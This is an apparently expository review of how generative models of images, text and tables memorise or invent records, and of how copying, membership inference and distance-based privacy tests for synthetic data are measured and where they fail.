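Researchers trained two models on 10,000 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset and added images from four sources. Some were more photographs from CIFAR-10 or photographs of other kinds of objects from CIFAR-100. The others were pictures of house numbers (SVHN) and handwritten digits with added colour (MNIST), which looked least like the rest. Each added image went into only one model's training data, in 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 copies, so the other model served as a comparison.

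López Amado and colleagues then generated 100,000 images from each model. The added images appeared in the output only when the training data contained about eight or more copies of them, whichever source they came from. With four copies or fewer, the rate was at most 0.25 near-copies of an image per 100,000 outputs. Randomly resampling the training data would have produced even an image with a single copy about nine times.

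The critical noise scale, σ꜀, gave different results. López Amado and colleagues flagged an image if its σ꜀ was higher than that of 95% of the images from the same source that neither model had seen, so the false-positive rate was 5%. The next table shows the results for added images that never appeared in the output.

| Source of the added images | Flagged although never generated |
|---|---|
| Colourised MNIST digits | 88.2% |
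| SVHN house numbers | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 25.6% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 22.0% |

Among the coloured digits, σ꜀ flagged eight of the twelve images with a single copy and all twelve with two copies. Training on a single coloured digit tripled its median σ꜀ relative to the model not trained on it, while training on a single extra CIFAR-10 photograph raised it by only 2%. The models retained isolated images even when they never generated them, but typical images with few copies mostly blended into what the models had learned from similar ones.

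As a training set grows, a model can also retain information about its training images after it has mostly stopped copying them. In another experiment, a model trained on 2,000 photographs produced only four near-copies in 50,000 outputs, but σ꜀ still distinguished training images from new ones with a score of 0.90, on the same scale as the membership tests. With 10,000 photographs and the same amount of training, σ꜀ could no longer distinguish them.

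Retention may matter even if the record never appears in the output, provided other people can use the model itself. In tests on Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, the model was better at restoring missing quarters of images that it retained more strongly. Such restoration might be possible if a hospital shares its generator, but not if it publishes only a table of artificial rows. López Amado and colleagues tested only images, so it is uncertain how well the measure would work for records with categories.

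### Unusual text leaves less trace in synthetic text

A similar gap between model and output appears in language models. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) further trained the language model Mistral-7B on movie reviews, news articles and sentence pairs, then used it to write synthetic versions. They added extra texts to the training data, each appearing 12 times, and tested whether someone could detect them from the model's probabilities or from the synthetic text alone. Some of these texts were ordinary examples from the same source, and others were artificial and much less predictable. The table uses the same scale as before, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

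| Dataset | Inserted text | Detection from the model | Detection from its synthetic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | ordinary | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Movie reviews | unusual | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| News articles | ordinary | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| News articles | unusual | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Sentence pairs | ordinary | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Sentence pairs | unusual | 1.00 | 0.53 |

The unusual texts were easier to detect than the ordinary ones in the model, but harder in its output. Length may explain part of this, because the ordinary texts had 30 words in two of the datasets and all the other texts had 50. But the pattern also appeared when Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues gradually made the artificial texts less predictable, until they were practically random words. Detection from the model kept improving, while detection from the synthetic text improved at first and then fell towards chance.

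This is probably because the model wrote its synthetic text in response to prompts for ordinary reviews or articles, which are very unlikely to produce a string of random words. When the unusual texts had their own category label and some prompts asked for that category, the score for sentence pairs rose from 0.53 to 0.77. A tabular generator could have the same problem if its user asks for extra rows from a rare category, because the request makes the few people in that category more likely to appear.

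Little of this exposure came from word-for-word copying. In one experiment with 50-word texts, about 30 of each text's word pairs also appeared in the synthetic text when the model had trained on that original, compared with 28 when it hadn't. Sequences of eight words almost never appeared in either case. The test relied on slight shifts in how often words occurred together. Similarly, a table can expose an outlier without containing that person's combination of attributes.

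In that series of experiments, texts that began normally and became unusual later were the easiest to detect from the output, with scores of up to 0.76 for reviews and 0.72 for news. The model will often write an ordinary opening, and it can then continue into what it has memorised. A tabular generator can do something similar when it completes a row from a single donor.

*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, a 2026 study of memorisation, provides some further evidence from ordinary use of language models. The model Comma generated text without a prompt, and 1,767 of its outputs contained a passage of at least 50 tokens from the training data. The first 50 tokens of the longest copied passage in each output occurred only once in the training data in 18% of cases and at least 100 times in 40%. But half of the complete passages occurred only once. Some copied passages therefore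 start with text found in many documents and continue with text found in only one.

These percentages don't show whether the model is more likely to copy rare text than common text. To tell, we would need to know what share of the training data occurs only once. If nearly all of it does, for example, 18% is a low share.

### Where the evidence still conflicts

Other recent work on language models mostly finds that common text is easier to memorise. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) reports that sequences the models had not memorised tended to contain less frequent tokens, but some rare sequences were memorised and some common ones were not. *Memory Dial* (2026) describes a training method that adjusts how much a model memorises. Rare sequences stayed less probable than common ones at every setting, but their probability rose the most, by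 a factor of about 1,200 between the lowest setting and a high one. As with the two patients at the start, which group appears more memorised depends on whether one compares probabilities or increases in probability.

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) offers a reason why a rare sequence may sometimes need fewer repetitions than a common one to be memorised. In the Pythia language models, training on other text interfered with the memorisation of heavily duplicated sequences and made the models forget them, which would explain why those sequences needed so many copies. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues also cite several earlier studies in which rare or atypical texts were overrepresented among those that language models had memorised. They leave open whether their own result extends to models that write one token at a time.

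The two image studies don't fully agree about output either. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues found that unusual faces appeared later in training than typical ones, whereas López Amado and colleagues found that typical and atypical images both needed about eight copies in the training data to appear. The second experiment may have missed a modest effect, because it doubled the number of copies at each step and looked only at the finished models. Its atypical images were also of a completely different kind from the rest, while the unusual faces in the first study were still faces.

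The census records most unlike the others were the easiest to detect from synthetic tables, but the least predictable texts were the hardest to detect from synthetic text. One possible reason is that a table limits how strange a record can be. Even an unusual person has an age, a sex and an occupation from the same lists as everyone else, and the generator has to fill in those columns in every row. A random string of words shares no such structure with an ordinary movie review. The table experiments also used only 1,000 training records, so each person had more influence on the generator.

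For tables, the evidence that rare records are more exposed is fairly strong, but it doesn't establish that generators output these records more often than they would from general patterns alone. Stadler and colleagues and Meeus and colleagues trained many generators with and without the same person's record, the comparison that the definition of copying requires. They then measured how well a classifier could tell the two cases apart. Counting how often the person's full combination of attributes appeared in each case would show how much of that exposure came from copying.

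## How copying is measured

Testing directly whether a model has copied a record requires training the model many times with and without that record. Data holders therefore usually compare the output with the training file, by counting matches or measuring distances.

### Replicated uniques

The table compares the ten patients with ten artificial rows to find replicated uniques, the combinations that are unique in both.

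| Combination | Patients | Artificial rows |
|---|---|---|
| F, 15–64, clerk, none | 3 | 3 |
| M, 15–64, clerk, asthma | 2 | 1 |
| M, 0–14, none, asthma | 2 | 1 |
| F, 65+, none, diabetes | 1 | 0 |
| M, 15–64, pilot, none | 1 | 2 |
| F, 65+, pilot, diabetes | 1 | 1 |
| F, 15–64, pilot, none | 0 | 1 |
| M, 15–64, clerk, none | 0 | 1 |

Three combinations are unique among the patients and five among the artificial rows, but only the female pilot's is unique in both. The healthy male pilot's combination doesn't count, because it appears twice in the output. The measure therefore misses unique patient combinations that a model reproduces more than once.

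In practice, one counts uniques on keys, which are a few attributes that an outsider might already know about a person. *Practical privacy metrics for synthetic data* (Raab, Nowok and Dibben, 2026) uses sex, age, region and size of town as keys for a Polish survey of 5,000 people. On these keys, 2,419 people were unique. A synthetic file of the same size, generated by synthpop's decision trees, contained 1,134 of their combinations, 743 of them exactly once. The other 391 appeared at least twice, so the count of replicated uniques leaves out about a third of the original uniques that reappeared.

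A row that matches a person's keys can still be wrong about their other attributes, so Raab, Nowok and Dibben also measure how often someone who looks up a person's keys would learn another attribute. For a depression score, 65% of the people had keys that appeared in the synthetic file. For 34%, all the matching rows had the same score, so the file seemed to reveal it. That score was correct for 9.5% of the people, which is less than three in ten of those whose score seemed to be revealed.

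### Which share matters to an intruder

The 743 replicated uniques were 31% of the original uniques and 40% of the 1,867 uniques in the synthetic Polish file. Jackson and colleagues argue that the second share matters more, because an attacker sees only the synthetic data. Someone who notices an unusual row wants to know how likely it is to correspond to a real, unique person.

Their school data show how far the two shares can diverge. In the simplest version of their method, each cell's synthetic count is a draw from a Poisson distribution whose mean is the original count. A cell with one pupil then has a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of having one again. A designer can also give all empty cells a small mean, such as 0.1, so that some produce pupils too. Applying their formulas to the counts in the school file gives these expected results.

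| Mean for empty cells | Replicated uniques | Share of original uniques | Share of synthetic uniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44,000 | 37% | 69% |
| 0.1 | 44,000 | 37% | 13% |

The same number of pupils reappear in both versions, but the second has about 284,000 additional unique rows from cells that were empty. An unusual row in the second version is therefore much less likely to match a real pupil who was unique.

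Raab (2024), in *Privacy risk from synthetic data*, rejects a denominator taken from the synthetic data because the aim is to measure the risk to people in the original data. Raab instead divides by the number of original records, which gives 15% for the Polish survey. Raab assumes an intruder who already knows a person's keys and searches for a matching row, whereas Jackson and colleagues assume one who starts with a row and tries to work out whether it belongs to a real person. The additional uniques in the school example make the second intruder's guess less reliable, but they don't make the first intruder's search for a particular pupil less likely to succeed. A data holder who is worried about both kinds of intruder needs to calculate both shares.

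### How many matches arise by chance

Neither share is evidence of copying unless it is compared with a baseline. Raab, McCall and Cavin (2025) provide one in *Four checks for low-fidelity synthetic data*, using the 1901 Census of Scotland. Their data included 5,364 employers in Midlothian, of whom 1,699 had a unique combination of sex, parish, disability, occupational group and age. They generated synthetic employers in two ways that ignore all relationships between the columns. One method used only the lists of permitted categories and the ranges of numbers. The other drew each column separately from its exact distribution. The table shows averages over 500 synthetic files.

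| Information used | Synthetic uniques | Replicated uniques | Share of original uniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories and ranges | 5,212 | 48 | 3% |
| Exact distribution of each column | 1,740 | 269 | 16% |

The first method uses no individual's combination of values, so its 48 matches are coincidental. Nearly all of the 269 matches are also coincidental. If an employer's rarest value belongs to 50 people, removing that employer's record makes the value only 2% less likely. The exception is an employer with a value that nobody else has, such as an age of 97, because that employer's combination could not appear without their record.

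The true baseline for a good generator may be well above 269 matches. Drawing columns independently produces many implausible people, while a generator that has learned how age relates to occupation will produce more rows that resemble real employers, and may therefore match more of them by chance. The 31% in the Polish survey would therefore need its own baseline.

A measure of what an outsider could learn about a person also needs a baseline. In the Polish survey, 89% of people answered "no" to a question about working abroad. The synthetic file seemed to reveal the answers of 2,605 people correctly, but 2,482 of those answers were "no", so anyone could have guessed most of them without the file.

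*An Energy-Driven Framework for Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) points out that the absence of exact matches isn't reassuring. Many analysts therefore measure distances between records, which can also detect near-copies.

### The distance-ratio rule

Fang and colleagues count an output as memorised if its nearest training record is less than a third as far away as the second-nearest. An output that is much closer to one person's record than to any other probably derives partly from that record. The one-third threshold comes from research on images, and Fang and colleagues describe it as empirical, meaning that it is based on experience rather than derived mathematically.

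Images consist entirely of numbers, but tables also have categories, so Fang and colleagues use a mixed distance. For two rows x and x′ in a table with M columns, it is

d(x, x′) = (N + C) / M,

where C is the number of categorical columns in which the two rows differ. N is the ordinary straight-line distance over all the numerical columns, rescaled so that the smallest such distance between rows becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. All the numerical columns together therefore count for no more than one categorical column.

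In the version of the patient file with exact ages, the female pilot with diabetes is 71. The other woman over 65 is 80 and has diabetes but no occupation. If the differences in age range from 0 to 70 years, an artificial female pilot of 68 with diabetes is at a distance of (3/70)/4, or about 0.01, from the real pilot and (12/70 + 1)/4, or about 0.29, from the other woman. The ratio of the two distances is about 0.04, so the artificial pilot counts as a copy.

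The artificial pilot would count as a copy at any age from 32 to 80, because the second-nearest patient always differs in a category. An artificial healthy female clerk of 36 would not count, because the nearest real clerks are 38 and 31, which gives a ratio of 2/5. The rule therefore treats a pilot 39 years younger than the nearest real patient as a copy, but not a clerk two years younger than the nearest real patient. The more isolated a patient is, the wider the range of outputs that the rule counts as copies of that patient.

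Duplicates cause the opposite error. If the hospital has two identical rows for the pilot, an exact copy has a distance of zero to both. Zero is not less than a third of zero, so the rule misses the copy. To avoid this problem, *Learning ω-Powered Conditional Distributions with Importance-Weighted Flow Matching* (2026) removes near-duplicate images from the training set before measuring distances. Some definitions in *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026) instead compare the nearest distance with the average distance to several neighbours.

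The share of outputs that the threshold labels as memorised by chance also differs between tables. Suppose the training records are spread evenly around an output in D numerical dimensions. The nearest record is then equally likely to be anywhere inside the sphere whose radius is the distance to the second-nearest. A sphere with a third of that radius has (1/3)ᴰ of the volume, so the rule would label that share of outputs as memorised even if the model copied nothing. The share is 33% with one dimension, 11% with two and 0.4% with five. Columns in real tables depend on one another, which reduces the effective number of dimensions and raises the share.

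Fang and colleagues' rescaling can further raise the share of outputs labelled as memorised, because subtracting the smallest distance makes ratios smaller. If the smallest distance is 2, distances of 3 and 6 become proportional to 1 and 4, and their ratio falls from a half to a quarter. This may partly explain why the rule labelled about 80% of outputs as memorised for the telescope data, which consist of measurements.

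### Distance to the closest record

The distance to closest record, or DCR, is the distance from an artificial row to the nearest training record. DCR alone can't distinguish copying from realism, since a good generator should produce rows that resemble real people. Analysts therefore set aside some real records, called a holdout, before training and use them for comparison.

One version measures the share of artificial rows that are closer to a training record than to any held-out record. *TabDLM* (2026) treats a share near 50% as ideal, which is correct if the training and held-out sets are the same size. With 9,000 training records and 1,000 held-out ones, the nearest record would be a training record 90% of the time by chance. *Creation begins with understanding* (2026) subtracts this chance share from the measured share.

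The share barely changes if a model copies only a few people. If a fraction s of the output consists of copies and the rest is equally likely to be closer to either set, the share is

s + (1 − s)/2 = 50% + s/2.

If 100 of 10,000 artificial rows were copies, about 50.5% of the rows would be closer to the training data than to a held-out set of the same size. For a model that copies nothing, the expected share is 50%. The standard error is half a percentage point, so nobody could use this measure to tell the two models apart.

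*The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2023) describes a pass-or-fail test that commercial products often use. The test measures how far each artificial row and each held-out record is from the nearest training record. A release passes if the 5th percentile of the distances for its artificial rows is at least as large as the 5th percentile for the held-out records. Among 10,000 artificial rows, the 5th percentile is roughly the 500th-smallest distance. A release with 400 near-copies of patients' records therefore passes if its other rows are slightly further from the training data than new patients would be.

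Two related tests often accompany this one. The first applies the same comparison to the ratio between the nearest and second-nearest distances, so it could also miss the 400 near-copies. The second, the identical match share, requires the output to have no more exact matches than the holdout. In the earlier file of 1,000 people, Good's estimator implies that about 80% of new people would have a combination already in the file. Suppose 20% of the output's rows have new combinations, 60% have combinations that several people in the file share, and 20% have singletons. The output passes because its 80% share of exact matches is no higher than the share expected in the holdout, even though only about 12% of the population has the singleton combinations.

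*A Systematic Evaluation of Generative Models on Tabular Transportation Data* (2025) measures distance in the opposite direction, from each real record to the nearest artificial row. It then compares a low percentile of these distances for the training records with the same percentile for the holdout. This is closer to what a data holder wants to know, because it can show which real people have an artificial row unusually close to them, though not whether the model produced that row because of their records.

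A large distance may also mean that the generator is bad. *CTTVAE* (2026) notes that models with high distances have often drifted away from the real distribution. A generator that outputs mostly impossible people would do well on every test in this group.

### Estimating the share of copied fragments

*Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* measures partial copying by comparing how often fragments from the training data appear in the output with how often they would appear by chance. In a table, a fragment would be a few attributes of a record.

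The derivation treats the model as a mixture. With probability λ it copies a fragment from the training data, and otherwise it draws fairly from all valid fragments. A copied fragment is always in the training data, while a fair draw is there with probability f. So

observed share = λ + (1 − λ)f,

and solving for λ gives

λ = (observed share − f) / (1 − f).

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely combinations of age, occupation and diagnosis, and the training file contains 400 of them. If 55% of the artificial rows have one of these 400, then λ = (0.55 − 0.40)/0.60, or 25%. The other 30 percentage points of matches come from fair draws.

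Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues knew f exactly because they used an artificial grammar, in which they defined the valid fragments and made the ones they compared equally likely. In a real table, f has to be estimated. Good's estimator can be used to estimate it, because f, the chance that a fair draw is already in the training data, is one minus the missing mass. For the file of 1,000 people, f is about 80%. If 90% of the output has combinations from the file, λ is 50%.

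The estimate becomes unstable when f is high, because a small error in either share is divided by a small number. If f is 95% and 1,000 artificial rows give an observed share with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, the standard error of λ is about 14 points.

A high λ does not prove that the model copied anyone. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the estimator counts every excess of training fragments as copying, whatever its cause. For example, a crude model of the 1,000 people might output only combinations that at least two of them share. Every row would then match the file and λ would be 100%, yet the output would contain no singletons.

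### Leave-one-out scores

The memorisation score of van den Burg and Williams is a leave-one-out score. It compares the probability a model gives a record when that record is in the training data with the probability when it is left out. The table shows the score for the female pilot over 65 with diabetes under three of the earlier models.

| Model | Probability with her record | Probability without it | Score |
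|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 patients, counts full combinations | 0.01% | 0% | infinite |
| 10,000 patients, treats occupation and diagnosis as unrelated | 0.01% | 0.008% | 0.2 |
| Ten patients, smoothing with α = 1 | 3.75% | 1.1% | 1.2 |

A count of replicated uniques couldn't separate the first two models, but their scores are completely different.

Calculating the score for each of 10,000 patients takes over 100,000 training runs if each calculation is repeated ten times to average out random variation. Van den Burg and Williams reduce this to 100 runs by dividing the records into ten groups and training ten models, each on all but one group. They do this ten times, with new groups each time. Every record is then in the training data for 90 runs and left out of ten, and the score compares the record's average probability in the two cases.

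Van den Burg and Williams's experiments with variational autoencoders on images show that other checks can miss what the score detects. Analysts often look for overfitting by comparing a model's loss on training data with its loss on test data. In one model of handwritten digits, the two losses showed no visible gap, but one image still had a score of about 80. The model treated that image as an extreme outlier when it was left out of the training data and as an ordinary example of its digit when it was included. They also calculated whether each training image was closer to the nearest generated image than to the nearest held-out one. This distance measure did not correlate strongly with the score.

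The score requires a model that can calculate or approximate the probability of a record, which generative adversarial networks can't do directly. It also measures only the record's own combination of attributes, so it misses partial copies, such as the artificial record of a male pilot whose diabetes comes from the female pilot's record.

### Membership inference

Membership inference, in the strict form that Stadler and colleagues used, is a randomised experiment on one record. Some training sets include the record and others don't, but they do not otherwise differ systematically. If a classifier can tell the resulting releases apart better than by guessing, its success must be due to that record.

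The classifier is a more general test of dependence than the leave-one-out score because it can use any trace of the record, including partial matches and changes in how often a category appears. It needs only the artificial rows. But its success doesn't show that the model copied the person's combination, as the earlier results for IndHist illustrate.

A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one. *CoRTeC* (2026) notes that failed attacks rule out leakage only to the extent that the attacks are strong. It therefore includes a positive control, which replaces the artificial rows with 900 real training records. If an attack can't detect even those, its failure on the actual release isn't evidence against leakage.

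The strict version is also slow. Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025), in *The DCR Delusion*, trained 1,000 models to build the classifier for each person and another 1,000 to evaluate it. *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* (2026) gives the example of a company that releases synthetic versions of billions of records every week and has no time to train additional models.

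*CoRTeC* uses a version that needs less computation because it tests many people against the same release. It takes 3,000 candidates, half of them from the training data, and measures how well an attack separates the two halves. The result is an average, which can hide the people at greatest risk. Suppose an attack identifies 15 of the 1,500 training records perfectly and can only guess about the rest. It would score 0.505 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The standard error with this many candidates is about 0.01, so the release would appear to protect everyone.

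### Releases that pass distance tests and still expose people

Yao and colleagues checked whether distance tests agree with membership inference. They used three generators on three datasets, and in each of the nine cases they tested the 100 people who seemed most vulnerable. In seven cases, every release passed all three tests: distance to closest record, the ratio of nearest distances and identical matches. In the other two, at most 12% of releases failed. Yet in most cases the membership inference classifier scored at least 0.6 for a substantial share of the people, and above 0.8 for some. It did just as well on the releases that passed as on all releases.

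People other than those selected were also at risk. Yao and colleagues tested all 1,000 people in the training set of one generator, a Bayesian network trained on census data. The classifier scored at least 0.6 for 200 of them and at least 0.8 for 54, and every release passed again.

The distance tests can miss a copied value. Only one person in the census data has "Holland-Netherlands" as their native country. When CTGAN trained on this person's record, 92% of its releases contained the value, compared with none when it trained without the record. The model had clearly copied the value, but the artificial rows that contained it differed from the person's record in other columns and weren't the closest rows to it. A distance over 15 columns gives little weight to a single category, even a revealing one.

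The diffusion models TabDDPM and ClavaDDPM gave similar results. All 20 releases passed the distance test, but in most of them, an attack that used only the artificial rows identified more than 5% of the training records it examined without misidentifying any of 200 records from outside the training set. If distance protected people, average distance and attack success should have a strongly negative correlation. Yao and colleagues report four correlations, which lie between −0.03 and 0.47. Each is based on only ten releases, so they are imprecise, but they don't support using distance to measure privacy.

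Many organisations still rely on these tests. *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2026) reports that half of the leading vendors use only these tests to demonstrate privacy to clients. The tests don't compare results with and without a given person's data, and they evaluate a single dataset instead of the model that generated it.

In their earlier study, Ganev and De Cristofaro worked only with synthetic datasets that had passed the similarity tests. They recovered between 78% and 100% of the outliers in the training data, and every record they recovered was correct. The result held for five generators and five datasets. Training the generator with differential privacy didn't prevent the recovery, because the test scores still came from the unprotected records.

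Most of the leakage came from those scores, which many products show to their users. The attack also required repeated access to both the model and the tests, so a hospital that publishes one table and keeps its scores private doesn't face it. The hospital could still expose patients in the way Yao and colleagues found, because their attacks on the three older generators needed only one release from each model.

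## Why models invent combinations and how invention is measured

An artificial row that resembles no training record passes every test for copying, but it may describe a person who cannot exist. Models invent combinations because they simplify, and the resulting combinations can describe real kinds of people missing from the training file as well as impossible ones.

### Recombining attributes

The simplest cause is a relationship that the model leaves out. Suppose a model of the ten patients draws a sex, then an age band and an occupation separately for that sex, and finally a diagnosis that depends on sex and age band. Three of the five female patients are of working age, one of the five is a pilot, and all the working-age women are healthy. The model therefore produces a healthy female pilot of working age with probability

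1/2 × 3/5 × 1/5 × 1 = 6%.

Two of the five male patients are under 15, one of the five is a pilot, and both boys have asthma. A boy pilot with asthma therefore has probability

1/2 × 2/5 × 1/5 × 1 = 4%.

The file contains neither a working-age woman who is a pilot, which is a common enough combination in reality, nor a boy who is a pilot, which is impossible. The model generates both because it leaves out the link between age and occupation within each sex. Adding that link removes both, because none of the three working-age women in the file is a pilot and neither of the two boys is. If anything, the file contains slightly more evidence against the real combination than against the impossible one.

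| Output of this model | Number of combinations | Share of output |
|---|---|---|
| In the file | 6 | 44% |
| Invented but possible | 7 | 44% |
| Impossible (boy pilots and boy clerks) | 2 | 12% |

A larger file would help. With a thousand boys and a thousand working-age women, a few of the women would probably be pilots and none of the boys would be, so a model that included the link could learn the difference. But each additional column splits these groups into smaller ones, and eventually the model has to ignore some relationships or repeat its training records.

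### Outputs between two people

A variational autoencoder generates rows by decoding random points, many of which lie between the points that represent real people. Suppose one lies halfway between a healthy female clerk of working age and the female pilot over 65 with diabetes. The two women differ in three columns, and the decoder might give either woman's value a 50% chance in each. If it draws the columns separately, one in eight rows from this point will be a healthy female pilot of working age. Under the same assumptions, one in eight rows from a point halfway between a boy with asthma and the healthy male pilot will be a boy pilot with asthma.

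A decoder that always chooses the most likely value for each attribute can still invent combinations. As the point moves from the boy towards the pilot, the decoder may switch the occupation to "pilot" before it switches the age band to 15–64, and every point between the two switches then produces a boy who is a pilot.

### Interpolation in diffusion models

Diffusion models can also produce outputs that fall between groups of training examples. Aithal, Maini and colleagues studied this in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024), using data simple enough to show exactly which outputs were wrong. They trained a diffusion model on 50,000 numbers drawn from three narrow clusters centred on 1, 2 and 3, then used it to generate 100 million new numbers. Some fell in the gaps between clusters, where there were no training numbers and the true probability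 was practically zero.

These outputs became rarer with more training data and with more denoising steps. When Aithal and colleagues moved the third cluster farther from the second, from 3 to 4, far fewer outputs fell between the two. With 25 clusters in a square grid, the model produced in-between outputs only between nearest neighbours.

Aithal and colleagues attribute the outputs in the gaps between clusters to smoothing. In the earlier example with records at 0 and 1, the best estimate of the original at low noise is almost exactly 0 for a noisy point at 0.4 and almost exactly 1 for a point at 0.6. A neural network has difficulty learning such an abrupt jump and learns a gradual slope, so a point near the middle may stay there. When Aithal and colleagues replaced the network with the exact function for the three clusters, they saw no outputs in the gaps. Smoothing is also useful because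 it keeps the model from only copying its training records.

Experiments with images by Aithal and colleagues suggest that the problem extends beyond numbers on a line. One set of training images had three columns, one for a triangle, one for a square and one for a pentagon, and each shape had a 50% chance of appearing. About 5% of the generated images contained the same shape twice, which no training image did. The share grew when new models trained on the output of earlier ones. A model trained on 5,000 photographs of hands produced some with missing or extra fingers. Aithal and colleagues think that the model interpolates here between its internal representations of images, not between pixels, but the evidence is less direct than for the clusters.

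*Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (2025) builds on this explanation by trying to make the model pull samples in the gaps between clusters more strongly towards the clusters. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) points out that interpolation isn't always a fault, citing work that steers image models towards desirable attribute combinations absent from the training data.

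*Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM* (Ashiq, Arora and colleagues, 2026) questions whether smoothing is the whole cause. It compares two ways of generating outputs from the same trained model. DDPM adds a little noise at each denoising step, and DDIM doesn't. For well-separated clusters, the paper proves that an output first moves quickly towards the line between the two nearest clusters and then along it. Near the midpoint, the pull towards either cluster is weak, so DDIM can finish before the output reaches one. This can happen even with the exact function. The noise in DDPM usually moves the output away from the midpoint.

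In experiments with 25 clusters, DDIM produced more outputs in the gaps between clusters than DDPM did, however many steps it took. Adding a few noisy steps at the end reduced the number of these outputs.

The proof doesn't fully explain that difference. Ashiq and colleagues note that, under mild conditions, the two methods produce the same distribution if the function is exact and there is no numerical error. In that case, starting points from which DDIM gets stuck must be very rare. The much larger difference in the experiments probably comes from errors in the learned function, which fresh noise can partly correct. If so, smoothing still does damage, and the sampling method determines how much.

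These interpolation experiments used clusters of points and images, not tables of categories. But *Generating Feasible and Diverse Synthetic Populations Using Diffusion Models* describes a generator that turns categories into numbers, runs diffusion on them, and then picks the highest-scoring category in each column. If an output fell between the boy and the male pilot, this last step could take the age from one and the occupation from the other, producing a row that looks as definite as any other.

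### Why the training data don't separate the two kinds

Wong (2025), in *'Generalization is hallucination' through the lens of tensor completions*, argues that valid and false inventions have the same mathematical origin. The possible combinations can be pictured as a grid with one cell for each. Training a language model on sentences constrains its predictions only after openings that occur in the data. After other openings, training does not force the probability of a false continuation towards zero, and a model with limited capacity tends to fill in some of the corresponding cells as a side effect of fitting the rest.

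Wong tested this on very small language models trained on random sets of three-word sentences, counting the new sentences whose third word the model predicted from the first two with at least 95% confidence. There were 5 to 20 times as many of these as training sentences, and smaller models had more of them when given the same training set.

However, the test supplied the first two words, which a model writing freely might rarely put together. The counts are therefore better evidence of how a model would continue an unfamiliar opening than of what it normally writes. For tables, this behavior matters most when a user fixes some attributes and asks the model to fill in the rest.

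In one of Wong's examples, a model completes "mice eats" with "cheese", which a user would probably accept despite the grammar. In another, with the same structure, it concludes that Jack and John are siblings, which doesn't follow from its training data. According to Wong, only contradicting data could rule out the false sentence. This claim is too strong for a model with useful knowledge from earlier training, but it applies to a generator that has only the ten patients. *A Large Language Model for Feasible and Diverse Population Synthesis* makes a similar point about population generators, most of which have no explicit way to distinguish sampling zeros from structural zeros.

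### Checking against held-out records

To tell sampling zeros from structural zeros, an evaluator needs information that the model didn't have. Garrido and colleagues counted an invented combination as a sampling zero if it appeared in any of their 14,054 Danish test records, and as a structural zero otherwise.

They compared a variational autoencoder with a Wasserstein GAN (WGAN), an adversarial network trained to reduce the Wasserstein distance between the real and artificial distributions. As baselines, they also drew each column separately from its own distribution and drew every value completely at random. They generated 200,000 people with each method. The table, calculated from their results, shows how many structural zeros each method produced for every sampling zero it recovered.

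| Possible combinations | WGAN | Variational autoencoder | Columns drawn separately | Completely random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,801 | 20 | 21 | 24 | 25 |
| 830 million | 140 | 202 | 3,234 | 238,000 |

In the smaller table, which has only the municipalities where trips start and end, the methods hardly differed. The larger table adds job sector, education, income, age and gender. On that table, the autoencoder produced about 45% more structural zeros per sampling zero than the WGAN, and drawing the columns separately was far worse than either. The WGAN had the lowest ratio in seven of the eight tables tested, and the autoencoder was about 5% better in the other.

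Garrido and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two models are trained. An autoencoder is penalized heavily if it gives a training record almost no probability, so it spreads probability widely, including over the gaps between groups of records. An adversarial network tends to concentrate on some groups and omit others. Its output looks more realistic but is less varied.

A method can easily recover sampling zeros if it is also allowed to produce nonsensical combinations. In the smaller table, the test records had 325 combinations that the training records lacked. Random drawing found all of them, but neither neural network did. A useful measure therefore has to count both the sampling zeros a method recovers and the nonsensical combinations it produces.

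With so few test records, the results can be badly biased. Suppose a generator invents only real combinations, each shared by one person in two million, or about three people in Denmark. Each combination would have a 0.7% chance of appearing in the test records, so the test would count about 142 structural zeros for every sampling zero. That ratio is as bad as the WGAN's in the larger table, even though every invented combination is real.

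This bias penalises a model more when the real combinations it invents are rarer, so it can distort comparisons between models. The autoencoder spreads probability more widely, so some of its extra "structural zeros" may be real but rare combinations missing from the test records. The comparison with random drawing is safer because the difference is so large. Garrido and colleagues call these indicators only a partial validation.

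### A large survey in place of the population

Kim and Bansal reduced this bias by treating the pooled Korean survey as the population. Their 5% training sample contained 11.7% of the survey's 264,005 combinations, and those combinations covered 56.4% of the people surveyed. Researchers can then check whether each generated combination occurs in the other 95% of the survey.

They measured the output in two ways:

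precision = generated records whose combination exists in the population / all generated records

recall = people in the population whose combination the model generated / all people in the population.

Precision and recall both count records, not distinct combinations, so a combination shared by 500 people contributes 500 times as much to recall as one that only a single person has. Resampling the training records gives 100% precision, because it never invents a combination, but its recall cannot exceed 56.4%. The next table gives the results for the standard models and for the diffusion model in *Generating Feasible and Diverse Synthetic Populations Using Diffusion Models*, when each generates as many people as the population has.

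| Method | Distinct combinations | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | about 31,000 | 56.4% | 100% |
| Bayesian network | 303,723 | 78.4% | 73.7% |
| Variational autoencoder | 355,277 | 81.0% | 71.8% |
| WGAN | 279,336 | 80.2% | 79.7% |
| Diffusion model | 288,862 | 83.8% | 81.1% |

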